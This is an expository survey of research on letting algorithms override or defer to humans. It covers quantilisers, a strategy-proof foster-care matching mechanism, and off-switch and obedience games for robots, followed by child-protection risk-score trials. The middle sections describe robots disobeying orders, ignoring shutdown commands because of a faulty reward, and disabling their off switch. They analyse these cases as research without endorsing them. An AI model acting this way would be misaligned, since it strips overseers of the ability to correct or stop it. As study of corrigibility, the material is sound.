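Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a jumping robot was rewarded for leaning forward rather than moving forward without falling. The quantilisers beat full optimisation in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory offered no guarantee for the robot task.

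Researchers disagree about how useful the idea is for advanced AI. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) names quantilisers as a possible way forward, because they might be easier to correct than systems that maximise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects that optimising less would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. That objection seems strongest when a system is meant to find solutions that people wouldn't. A placement office that mainly wants to do somewhat better than its own staff would lose less by optimising less.

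### Trusting a recommendation up to a point

The analysis of quantilisers compares the system with trusted people and doesn't account for lying. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2024) deals with inaccurate predictions and dishonest reports together, and its guarantee compares the result with the best possible assignment.

In the model, translated to foster care, every pairing of a child with a home has a publicly known value. Only the child's caseworker knows whether the home is suitable, and an unsuitable home is worth nothing. Each caseworker wants the most valuable suitable home for their own child and can lie only about which homes are suitable. An algorithm recommends a complete assignment of children to homes, but it has to guess which homes are suitable.

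Suppose two children, Nora and Omar, need homes:

| | Home 1 | Home 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nora | 10 | 9 |
| Omar | 6 | unsuitable |

The best assignment puts Nora in home 2 and Omar in home 1, for a total of 15. If the agency maximised the total based on the caseworkers' reports, Nora's caseworker could falsely refuse home 2. The agency would then give Nora home 1, since placing her there adds 10 to the total and placing Omar there adds only 6.

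Boost, the mechanism of Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, is deferred acceptance with bids. Each child applies to the homes on their caseworker's list in order of value, bidding each home's value, and homes prefer higher bids. If the algorithm recommended a match, the agency multiplies the bid by a number γ ≥ 1 that expresses its confidence in the algorithm.

Suppose the algorithm recommends the best assignment and γ is 2. Nora and Omar both apply to home 1. Nora bids 10 and Omar bids 6. The agency doubles Omar's bid to 12, so he gets home 1 and Nora moves on to home 2. The total is 15. Refusing home 2 would now leave Nora with no home. Lying never helps, because the caseworkers' reports can't change the order of the bids at each home.

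Suppose the algorithm makes the same recommendation, but home 2 is in fact unsuitable for Nora. Omar still gets home 1, and Nora gets nothing. The total is 6, although giving home 1 to Nora would have made it 10.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that Boost achieves a total within a factor of 1 + 1/γ of the best possible if the recommendation is right, and within a factor of 1 + γ however wrong it is.

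| Confidence (γ) | Guaranteed share if the recommendation is right | Guaranteed share however wrong it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% |

A recommendation that is only slightly wrong loses little value. Boost achieves at least γ/(1 + γ) of the value of the suitable matches in the recommended assignment. If γ = 4 and the recommendation is worth 80 per cent of the best total, the guarantee is 80 per cent of 80 per cent, or 64 per cent of the best total.

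No deterministic strategy-proof mechanism can improve on this trade-off. To see why when γ = 2, suppose all the homes below are suitable and the algorithm recommends home 1 for Pia and home 2 for Raj, for a total of 301.

| | Home 1 | Home 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pia | 199 | 200 |
| Raj | 99 | 102 |

1. The recommendation is right, so a mechanism that guarantees two thirds of the best total has to reach more than 200. It can do that only by placing both children.
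2. Suppose it puts Raj in home 1. If his caseworker refuses home 1, the recommendation is still right, so the mechanism must again place both children and Raj gets home 2. The lie pays, so a strategy-proof mechanism must put Pia in home 1 and Raj in home 2 from the start.
3. Now let Pia's caseworker refuse home 1. Pia can't get home 2, because then this lie would pay. The total is therefore at most 102, from Raj alone.
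4. But if home 1 really were unsuitable for Pia, the best total would be 299, from Pia in home 2 and Raj in home 1. The mechanism gets only about a third of it.

Shrinking the gaps between the values brings the share as close to one third as desired. So an agency that wants two thirds when the algorithm is right can't also guarantee more than a third when it is wrong. This limit exists because caseworkers can lie and the agency doesn't know whether the algorithm is right. If caseworkers were always honest, the agency could compute the best assignment from their reports and ignore the recommendation.

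The assumption that values are public is a strong one. If caseworkers could also misreport how much a home is worth, a recommendation would hardly help. Suppose two children want the same home and the algorithm recommends giving it to the first. To guarantee anything when the algorithm is wrong, the mechanism must give the home to the second child if that child's reported value is high enough, so the second child's caseworker would report a high value. A strategy-proof mechanism that does not use randomness therefore cannot offer a guarantee both when the recommendation is right and when it is wrong. The model also assumes that caseworkers rank suitable homes by their public value, which rules out disagreement about which suitable home is better.

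However, the worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on why the recommendation is wrong. It holds even if the algorithm's owner distorted the recommendation on purpose, provided the owner can't also alter the public values. But it applies only to the total, so one child can still lose everything, as Nora did.

The right choice of γ depends on how much the agency cares about the worst case. For any γ, the two guaranteed shares add up to 100 per cent. If the recommendation is right 70 per cent of the time and could be arbitrarily bad otherwise, the average guaranteed share is 50 per cent with γ = 1, 62 per cent with γ = 4 and 66 per cent with γ = 10, and it approaches 70 per cent as γ grows. An agency that cared only about this average would follow the algorithm completely whenever it was right more than half the time, and would set γ to 1 otherwise. An intermediate value suits an agency that would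 accept a lower average to avoid a disaster. Actual results may be much better than the guarantees, so an agency with good records should test several values of γ on past cases before choosing one.

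## A robot that may disobey an order

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues' mechanism had to guard against caseworkers who might lie. An override can also make sense when the system and the operator have the same goal, so nobody has a reason to lie, but the operator is sometimes mistaken about how to reach it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask when a robot that exists to serve a person should follow that person's orders. In their examples, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

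In their model, the operator orders an action at each step and the robot decides whether to carry it out. As in the model of chatbot raters, an action's value to the operator is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed or cost. Only the operator knows the weights. The robot's only goal is to get the operator as much value as possible. The operator orders each action with probability proportional to exp(value/β), and so sometimes errs, but less often when more is at stake. An operator with β close to zero almost always orders the best action, and one with a very large β orders almost at random.

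Suppose a commuter tells their car each morning which of two routes to take. The commuter only wants to arrive early, but misjudges the traffic and orders the slower route one day in five. A car that always obeys takes the slower route on those days. A car that has live traffic data and has inferred from past orders that the commuter cares about time can take the faster route every day.

Milli and colleagues prove that, if the robot's model is right, the best robot of this kind never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the operator never errs. All of the gain comes from disobedience, since a robot that follows every order can't do better than the person giving them. As the robot learns the weights, it comes to follow only the orders that are best. If the operator errs often, the robot can eventually gain more, but it learns more slowly because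 the orders are weaker evidence of what the operator wants.

### Simulated orders and missing features

The simulations gave the robot ten possible actions with ten features, drew the operator's weights at random and set β to 2. The robot estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that made the orders so far most probable. It did better than an obedient robot and became less obedient as it learned.

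Maximum likelihood isn't the best possible method, but it has two safety advantages. First, the robot obeys its first order if some set of weights, within a generous limit on their size, would make that order the best one. Second, the robot doesn't need an accurate value for β, the parameter that describes how error-prone the operator is. A wrong β scales all the estimated weights by the same factor, which doesn't change which action ranks highest.

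These results assume that the robot's model includes everything the operator cares about. Suppose the commuter orders the slower route one day in five to drop a child off at school. If the car's model only includes journey time, these orders look like the earlier misjudgements, and the car overrides its owner on the days when the order was right. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient and still did better than the one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

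They also propose a check. The robot obeys the first ten orders and works out whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. A robot with a complete model nearly always would, so one that would have disobeyed too many of them stays obedient from then on. This improved the results for robots whose models lacked features, without worsening them for the others. But the check wouldn't help the commuter, because a single order for the slower route could come from someone who likes long journeys. The car would therefore have followed that order and would pass.

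*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a worse failure. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot serves a person whose goals it has to learn. Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat two different actions as the same. The operator always orders the better of the two, so the robot predicts every order perfectly and passes the check, but it carries out the worse action every time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot ignores every order to shut down.

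Milli and colleagues accept that robots' models of people will almost certainly be wrong. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

### Asking before acting

A robot with a plan of its own can also ask before acting. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the robot three choices. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the operator either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Doing nothing has a value of zero.

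Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the operator with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting unasked is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

on average. An operator who knows which case it is and never errs allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so asking is worth 8. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

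Asking yields more than 4 if the error rate e is below one third. It yields 6.8 at an error rate of 10 per cent. At 40 per cent it yields 3.2, and the robot serves the operator better by not asking.

The threshold depends heavily on how confident the robot is in its plan:

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting unasked | Value of asking someone who never errs | Asking is better if the error rate is below |
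|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking an operator who never errs is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the plan might be either good or bad. If the operator can err, a confident robot has little to gain from asking and more to lose. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

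Asking may also take up the operator's time. If each question reduces the payoff by 1 in the example with an 80 per cent chance, the error rate has to be below one quarter instead of one third.

The two kinds of error need not be equally common or equally harmful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula with separate error rates for good and bad plans. In the example with an 80 per cent chance, an operator who stops every bad plan but also half of the good ones adds nothing, because asking is then worth 4, the same as acting without asking. An operator who allows every good plan and stops only one bad plan in ten still helps a little, because asking is worth 4.4. Wrongly stopping good plans therefore does more harm here than wrongly allowing bad ones. It is also harder to measure, because nobody finds out whether a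 stopped plan would have worked.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a smoother model of error, in which the operator mostly errs when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the plan's value follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from asking, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

σ²r − |μ|c.

Here c is the chance that the operator overrules the robot's best guess, and r measures how steeply the chance of approval rises with the plan's true value. So the robot gains from asking when it is unsure and the operator's answer depends strongly on whether the plan is good.

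### Why neither side gains by lying

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't limit the override in these models. The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes. The off-switch game has only two, the plan or nothing, so the theorem wouldn't apply even if the robot and the operator had different aims. Milli and colleagues' robot can choose among ten actions, but the theorem also assumes that the parties' preferences can conflict, and here both want whatever is best for the operator.

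If the robot and the operator use the pair of strategies that gives the operator the most value on average, neither can gain by changing its own strategy, because any gain for one would be a gain for both and no pair does better. Accuracy limits the override, so the robot should overrule the operator only when its own mistakes would lose less value than the operator's.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) let the operator send the robot a list of preferences before it decides. They find that an honest list is the operator's best choice, because the robot uses it only to serve the operator. The exception is when the operator's judgement is temporarily impaired, since misleading the robot may then be best by the operator's own assessment. The researchers expect honesty to be the best choice over repeated interactions but leave the proof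 to later work.

The operator can also be honest without being literal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot learns from a person's action in such games depends on the person's whole strategy. An operator might exaggerate a preference so that the robot learns it faster, and a robot that expects exaggeration isn't misled.

But shared aims alone aren't enough to escape the theorem. The doctor in the opening example and whoever controls the program may both want only the patient's recovery, yet either could gain by misreporting, because each is sure of their own ranking and doesn't revise it on seeing the other's. In the argument above, the robot and the operator start from the same beliefs, differ only in what they have observed, and treat each other's choices as evidence. If each instead keeps their own view of what is good for the operator, they in effect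 have different preferences, and the theorem applies again when there are three or more outcomes. Wängberg and colleagues treat the off-switch game as a potential conflict for this reason. They model an operator who errs as a rational one who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for them.

### A robot that is too sure of itself

The robot has to compare error rates using its own estimate of how often it is wrong. Suppose it estimates a 99 per cent chance that its plan is good, the real chance is 80 per cent, and the operator errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and asking 8.9, so it acts. In reality, acting is worth 4 and asking 6.8. A robot that compares many plans and proposes the one with the highest estimate is especially likely to make this mistake, because of the optimiser's curse.

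Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of preferences and gave a robot 30 noisy choices from each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the preferences never asked. Three methods that also tracked uncertainty made fairly similar decisions, though some were much cruder than others. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty, such as ordinary neural networks.

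In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to ask but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from, so designers can't just make the robot as unsure as possible. They also note that the operator's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide alone.

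Even a well-calibrated robot may have only a slight reason to ask. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that considers booking Alice an expensive hotel, whose value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice says yes 90 per cent of the time, and the hotel is worth 45 on average when she does, so asking is worth 40.5. But the assistant might mishear her. With these numbers, it does better not to ask if it mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, more than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

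Neth also doubts that an AI would always want free information. The proof that asking is worthwhile assumes that the AI maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or that allows for faults in its own reasoning, may sometimes have good reason, by its own standards, not to ask.

A robot with the wrong goal is harder to correct, because it misinterprets the orders that should correct it. In one of Carey's examples, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the operator, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The operator knows which value applies, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the robot's reward function contains a sign error. The faulty robot values the −50 outcome at 54 and takes the risky action whatever the operator orders. The operator therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, or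 2.5 on average. The operator can never gain more than 2 from the robot, so would be better off without it.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it too. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the operator can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But that works only if the robot can't avoid situations where the operator could shut it down.

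Rewarding shutdown has its own problems. A large reward makes even a robot that works properly shut itself down. If the reward only replaces what the robot would otherwise have earned, the robot will avoid the switch for even a tiny benefit. Carey instead recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further by making deference a separate goal that takes priority over the task. The paper proves that no single reward function can simultaneously guarantee five standard conditions for accepting correction in every environment of a broad class. In its alternative design, higher-priority safety goals rule out unacceptable actions before the robot considers the task. Such a robot would presumably accept shutdown even if it was sure that shutdown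 was a mistake. This protects an operator from a faulty robot, but it gives up the benefit of overruling the toddler.

### Information the operator lacks

An operator who reasons perfectly can still make a bad decision if the robot knows something they don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an operator who wants to delete some files with an AI assistant's help. The operator knows which version of the operating system the computer has, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

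| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the operator's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2, for an average payoff of 1. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The operator can then infer from being asked that the code is modern.

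A better remedy is for the assistant to mention which code it has. The assistant then always asks, the operator makes the right decision every time, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side knows everything the other knows, or can learn it from the other's messages, that side can make all the decisions without any loss. So the operator can safely keep the final say if the robot can pass on everything relevant it knows.

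However, partial improvements, such as telling the operator more or letting the assistant send a few more messages, can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant of the example, the assistant always asks an operator who knows only the first digit of the version number. If the operator knows the full number, the best policy has the assistant run one type of code without asking. These results assume that asking carries no penalty, that the operator is rational and that the two interact only once. Garber and colleagues also warn that the values in such a model may leave out some of what people want, so a policy that maximises them isn't always desirable.

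Asking is pointless if the operator would give the same answer regardless. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a high shelf when its sensors show that a bracket is giving way. Taking the item is worth −840 if the bracket is broken and 430 if it is sound. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent, so taking the item seems to be worth

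0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

The operator would therefore let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing the operator's decision, so the robot goes ahead with the dangerous grasp without asking. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator has reason to stop it when it asks. Without that understanding, the operator may still learn over time from accidents and earlier warnings.

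The robot in Tong's model can go ahead or ask, but it can't cancel its own plan, although cancelling would be the obvious solution in a real warehouse. Giving a robot that power creates a different risk. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig, 2026) studies assistants that may refuse a harmful instruction and identifies "safety traps", in which the assistant avoids harm indefinitely but never achieves what the person wanted.

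## Child-protection workers who see a risk score

Like a robot that asks before acting, many of the algorithms that public agencies use leave the decision to a person. Some of the best evidence on what people do with an algorithm's advice comes from child protection in the United States. When someone reports that a child may be abused or neglected, workers have to decide quickly whether to send an investigator. In some counties they see a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years.

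The worker is the operator here, and the scoring tool is the system. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem sets no limit, because there are only two outcomes, to investigate or not. A worker with the final say also has no reason to misreport a preference, since the shortlist in effect contains every option. A score that changes the worker's mind doesn't override them, because they still get what they end up wanting. Agencies use the word "override" for the reverse case, in which a worker goes against the tool's recommendation, so that case is called a "rejection" here to avoid confusion.

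### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in a large Colorado county that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The software showed the scores for a random set of households and hid them for the others. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. Teams of about five workers read each report aloud, could look up the score if it was shown, and talked until they agreed. They didn't have to consult the tool, but their notes show that they did in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could.

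The researchers measured harm with hospital records from the whole state. They averaged six measures into one index, scaled so that the control group had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

| Outcome per child | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
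| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Admissions with an injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

All six measures fell, but none of the falls is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. For injuries, the figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. The combined index is only just significant. Grimon and Mills registered the six measures in advance but not this way of combining them, and a simple count of distinct hospital visits gives a weaker result (p = 0.100).

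The largest effect was on the worst cases. When workers didn't see the score, 1.5 per cent of children fell in the top 1 per cent of the harm index for both groups combined, compared with about 0.6 per cent when workers saw it. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance either.

### Redirected attention

Extra investigations of high-scoring children do not explain this result. Teams investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the tool, and a high score made an investigation no more likely in either group. An earlier draft reported that decisions tracked the score slightly less closely when workers could see it, but Grimon and Mills withdrew that finding, which came from including 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody opened the tool.

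Workers have sensible reasons not to follow the score. It summarises a family's history but leaves out the current allegation, which often determines whether the law allows or requires an investigation. A child with no history may get a low score even when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires workers to investigate. Investigators had also visited 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

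Workers nevertheless seem to have chosen better. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, although the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Investigators, who didn't see the score, found injuries in about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent in the control group.

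The teams' notes suggest how this happened. With the score available, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words that distinguished past from present events, such as "prior" and "new". Nearly all the reduction in harm was in complicated cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss or whose notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers with the score spent less effort searching through a family's history, so they could think about what the new allegation meant given that history.

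This is plausible, but the trial can't separate the effect of the information in the score from the effect of being reminded to think about the family's history. A screen with the words "check the family's past" might have had part of the same effect.

### Northampton and Douglas counties

Workers followed the score more directly in a second trial. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and the trial randomised whether they received a risk score with the usual case records. When they had the score, they arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

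Fewer reports are weaker evidence of safety than fewer hospital visits, because reports depend on who sees the child. In Colorado, hospital measures of harm improved while the number of repeat reports hardly changed. More foster placements are good only if the children needed them. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a small effect.

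For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in a third county, Douglas County, Colorado, where workers discussed 207 reports. Some teams, chosen at random, had access to a risk score. They were told to discuss the case and reach an initial view before looking at the score.

When the score agreed with their view, workers noted this and moved on, never questioning the tool. They mostly ignored mid-range scores. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another considered such scores useless. The tool also displayed the predicted chance of foster placement at each score, which a team could have used to set a cut-off, but the workers discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

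When an extreme score contradicted their view, workers usually explained it away. They said the tool gave too much weight to old events or to particular risk factors, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. Some of these explanations were correct, since the tool didn't use the current report, but others were guesses. For example, workers sometimes attributed a high score to a parent's criminal record, which the tool didn't use.

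Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both teams had first decided against a new investigation. Scores and decisions were not significantly associated across the sample, but the sample is too small to rule out an association. Given the reported margin of error, the odds of an investigation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times as high when the score is ten points higher.

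The lack of an association also doesn't show that the scores were useless, because the Colorado trial found none either, and children there seem to have benefited. When teams see the score may matter more. Teams in that trial saw it before they deliberated, so it could shape the discussion, while those in Douglas County saw it after they had taken a position, which they then defended. Nobody has tested this explanation. The Douglas County recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers knew that researchers would study them.

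### A default that supervisors can reject

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool introduced in August 2016 does more than advise workers. It labels the highest-scoring reports for investigation by default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county later dropped that prediction because a high score might not mean serious abuse or neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by its Department of Human Services.

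A software fault soon after the launch showed what rejecting the default can achieve. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the decisions. Their data cover 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017.

| Group of reports | Share investigated |
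|---|---|
| Before the tool: would have had the label | 58% |
| With the tool: should have had the label | 71% |
| With the tool: had the label, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| With the tool: had the label by mistake | 57% |

Workers closed about a third of the labelled reports without an investigation. A binding rule would have sent investigators to every family with a mistaken label, but workers and supervisors spared 43 per cent of these families. They also often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. After these investigations, the agency offered services in more than half of the cases with understated scores and 15 per cent of the others, so the workers' suspicions were often justified.

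Workers were not as good at noticing overstated scores, except at the very top of the range. A "mistake" here means only a score that differs from what the model should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child, and we can't tell from the comparison how often workers caught such errors.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could still open the original records, which still held the missing information, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Both advantages could disappear. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced screeners followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had worked without them. Turnover in child protection is high, so a county could gradually lose the staff best able to spot a fault.

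The default may have reduced racial disparities. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared 79,725 Allegheny reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Before the tool, reports about Black children were about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. Afterwards, that gap narrowed by about 3 points, and the gap in removals from home fell by about half. Most of the change was among high-scoring reports, where the default applies. Because this was not a trial, other changes at the same time could explain part of the result. Two of the three researchers lead a research programme on such tools.

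Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, used data from more than a million maltreatment investigations and found mixed effects across counties. A good result in one agency is therefore only weak evidence that another agency will get the same result.

### Altered needs assessments

None of these studies reports workers falsifying information to change a score. The best evidence of that comes from a study of a different tool. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and Guha spent two years with a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that manages foster-care cases for the state. They observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff.

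Caseworkers there fill in the Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment, or CANS, for each foster child. It has 104 items, and the foster parents supply much of the information. It was originally meant to help people discuss a child's care. The state later had an algorithm use the answers to determine which mental health services the child should receive, what level of foster care the child needs and how much the state pays the foster parents. According to *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), the state needed some measure for setting pay and chose mental health needs. The state pays foster parents more when a child's assessment is worse.

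Caseworkers responded by exaggerating children's needs. Good foster homes are scarce and the basic rate is low, so a higher payment could keep a family from giving a child up. Some foster parents also pressed for higher payments. One supervisor described families who had received $1,500 for a previous child and demanded the same for the next. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to raise the scores without attracting attention.

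The incentive also works against good care. The agency repeats the assessment every six months and cuts foster parents' pay if the child is doing better.

Staff also changed scores for reasons other than money. If the algorithm recommended a residential centre and the centres were full, they changed the scores to fit an available placement. One consultant described a child who became so ill around the holidays every year that a foster parent had to stop work. The assessment covers only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the scores in advance. The raised scores were false under the form's rules, but they reflected a real need that the form had no way to record.

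Saxena (2023), in a summary of *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, says that the agency's data specialists discovered the false entries, that payments kept rising, and that inflated scores sent children to services they didn't need. The records also stopped being a reliable account of the children's health. Saxena and Guha relied on observation and interviews and didn't count altered assessments, so it is unknown how common the practice was.

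### Why a strategy-proof rule doesn't prevent this

Exaggerating a child's needs is different from misreporting a preference. Let R be the caseworker's true ranking of the possible placements, x the facts they enter about the child, and E(x) the evaluation that the algorithm computes from those facts. A rule f is strategy-proof in the reported rankings if, for every false ranking R′,

f(R, E(x)) is at least as high on R as f(R′, E(x)).

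The condition only compares outcomes that share the same x. The Wisconsin caseworkers changed x itself, so the condition doesn't cover what they did, because it doesn't compare f(R, E(x)) with f(R, E(x′)).

Suppose an agency offers a child only the homes licensed for the child's assessed level of need or higher, and lets the caseworker choose among them. If the caseworker answers the assessment accurately, the child is at level 4, and the only suitable home with a free place is an hour from the child's school. The caseworker prefers a home near the school, but it is licensed only for level 3, so no ranking can get it. If they understate the child's needs, the assessment drops to level 3, the nearer home joins the list, and they can choose it with an honest ranking. The rule therefore gives them no reason to misreport their preferences but does give them a reason to misreport the child's needs.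 To prevent both, the list would have to be independent of the caseworker's answers about the child as well as their ranking, as in the case of the doctor's notes.

The agency can at least check a factual claim, since a second assessor could visit the child, but nobody can inspect a caseworker's true ranking. A false ranking distorts one assignment. A false assessment can do more damage because it stays in the child's file, where therapists may rely on it and developers may use it to train the next model. If the foster parents in the nearer home lack the training for a child at level 4, the false entry hides what they would need to know.

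The results about foster-home assignment assume that each caseworker cares only about where their own child goes. But if a foster family's pay depends on the child's assessment, a caseworker who also wants to help the family financially has a reason to falsify the assessment, even when everyone agrees on the home. Setting pay separately from the assessment would remove that reason, but a shortage of places would still give caseworkers a reason to falsify assessments.

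### Binding rules remain untested

Workers who can ignore a score have little need to falsify it. The Colorado tool also gave workers little opportunity to do so, because it used past records and not the current report. In Wisconsin, by contrast, most of the staff whom Saxena and Guha interviewed said they had to use the placement level that CANS recommended. This fits the idea that workers who lose the power to reject an evaluation will start to alter its inputs. But the two agencies made different kinds of decisions, and only one tied money to the score, so the contrast is only suggestive.

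None of these studies compares a binding override with advice in a trial. Letting the algorithm decide alone in the Colorado trial would have conflicted with state law, so Grimon and Mills simulated it. Their rule selects the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores for investigation. They assumed, in the rule's favour, that children whom workers had investigated but the rule would not select would have been no worse off without an investigation. Even so, under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps a child, the rule did no better than workers who saw the score, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. The rule would also have selected more Hispanic and low-income children.

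They then considered a milder override that would make investigations compulsory only at the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom workers didn't investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the score was hidden and only 0.1 above when workers could see it. Compulsory investigations might therefore have prevented much harm if workers had lacked the score, but far less once they had it. In this agency, showing workers the score seems to have achieved most of what a binding rule could have, although the estimate rests on few children (p = 0.070).

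Both simulations use records made when the score was only advisory. If a score of 20 forced an investigation, workers who thought the investigation pointless would have a reason to leave certain details out of a family's file, and the scores would change.

The studies also can't show how workers would report under a rule that combined their ranking of homes with the system's, because none of the studies used such a rule. The hotline workers made a yes-or-no decision, and the Wisconsin caseworkers filled in a form. We can still only guess how often caseworkers would falsely refuse homes, as Gil's caseworker did.

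Where the law allows it, an agency could learn about both questions by making the evaluation binding in a random set of cases and advisory in the rest. It would need to compare the workers' entries in the two groups as well as the children's outcomes. If assessments bunched just below the level that triggers an unwanted placement only in the binding group, that would be strong evidence that workers were altering the inputs to regain control.
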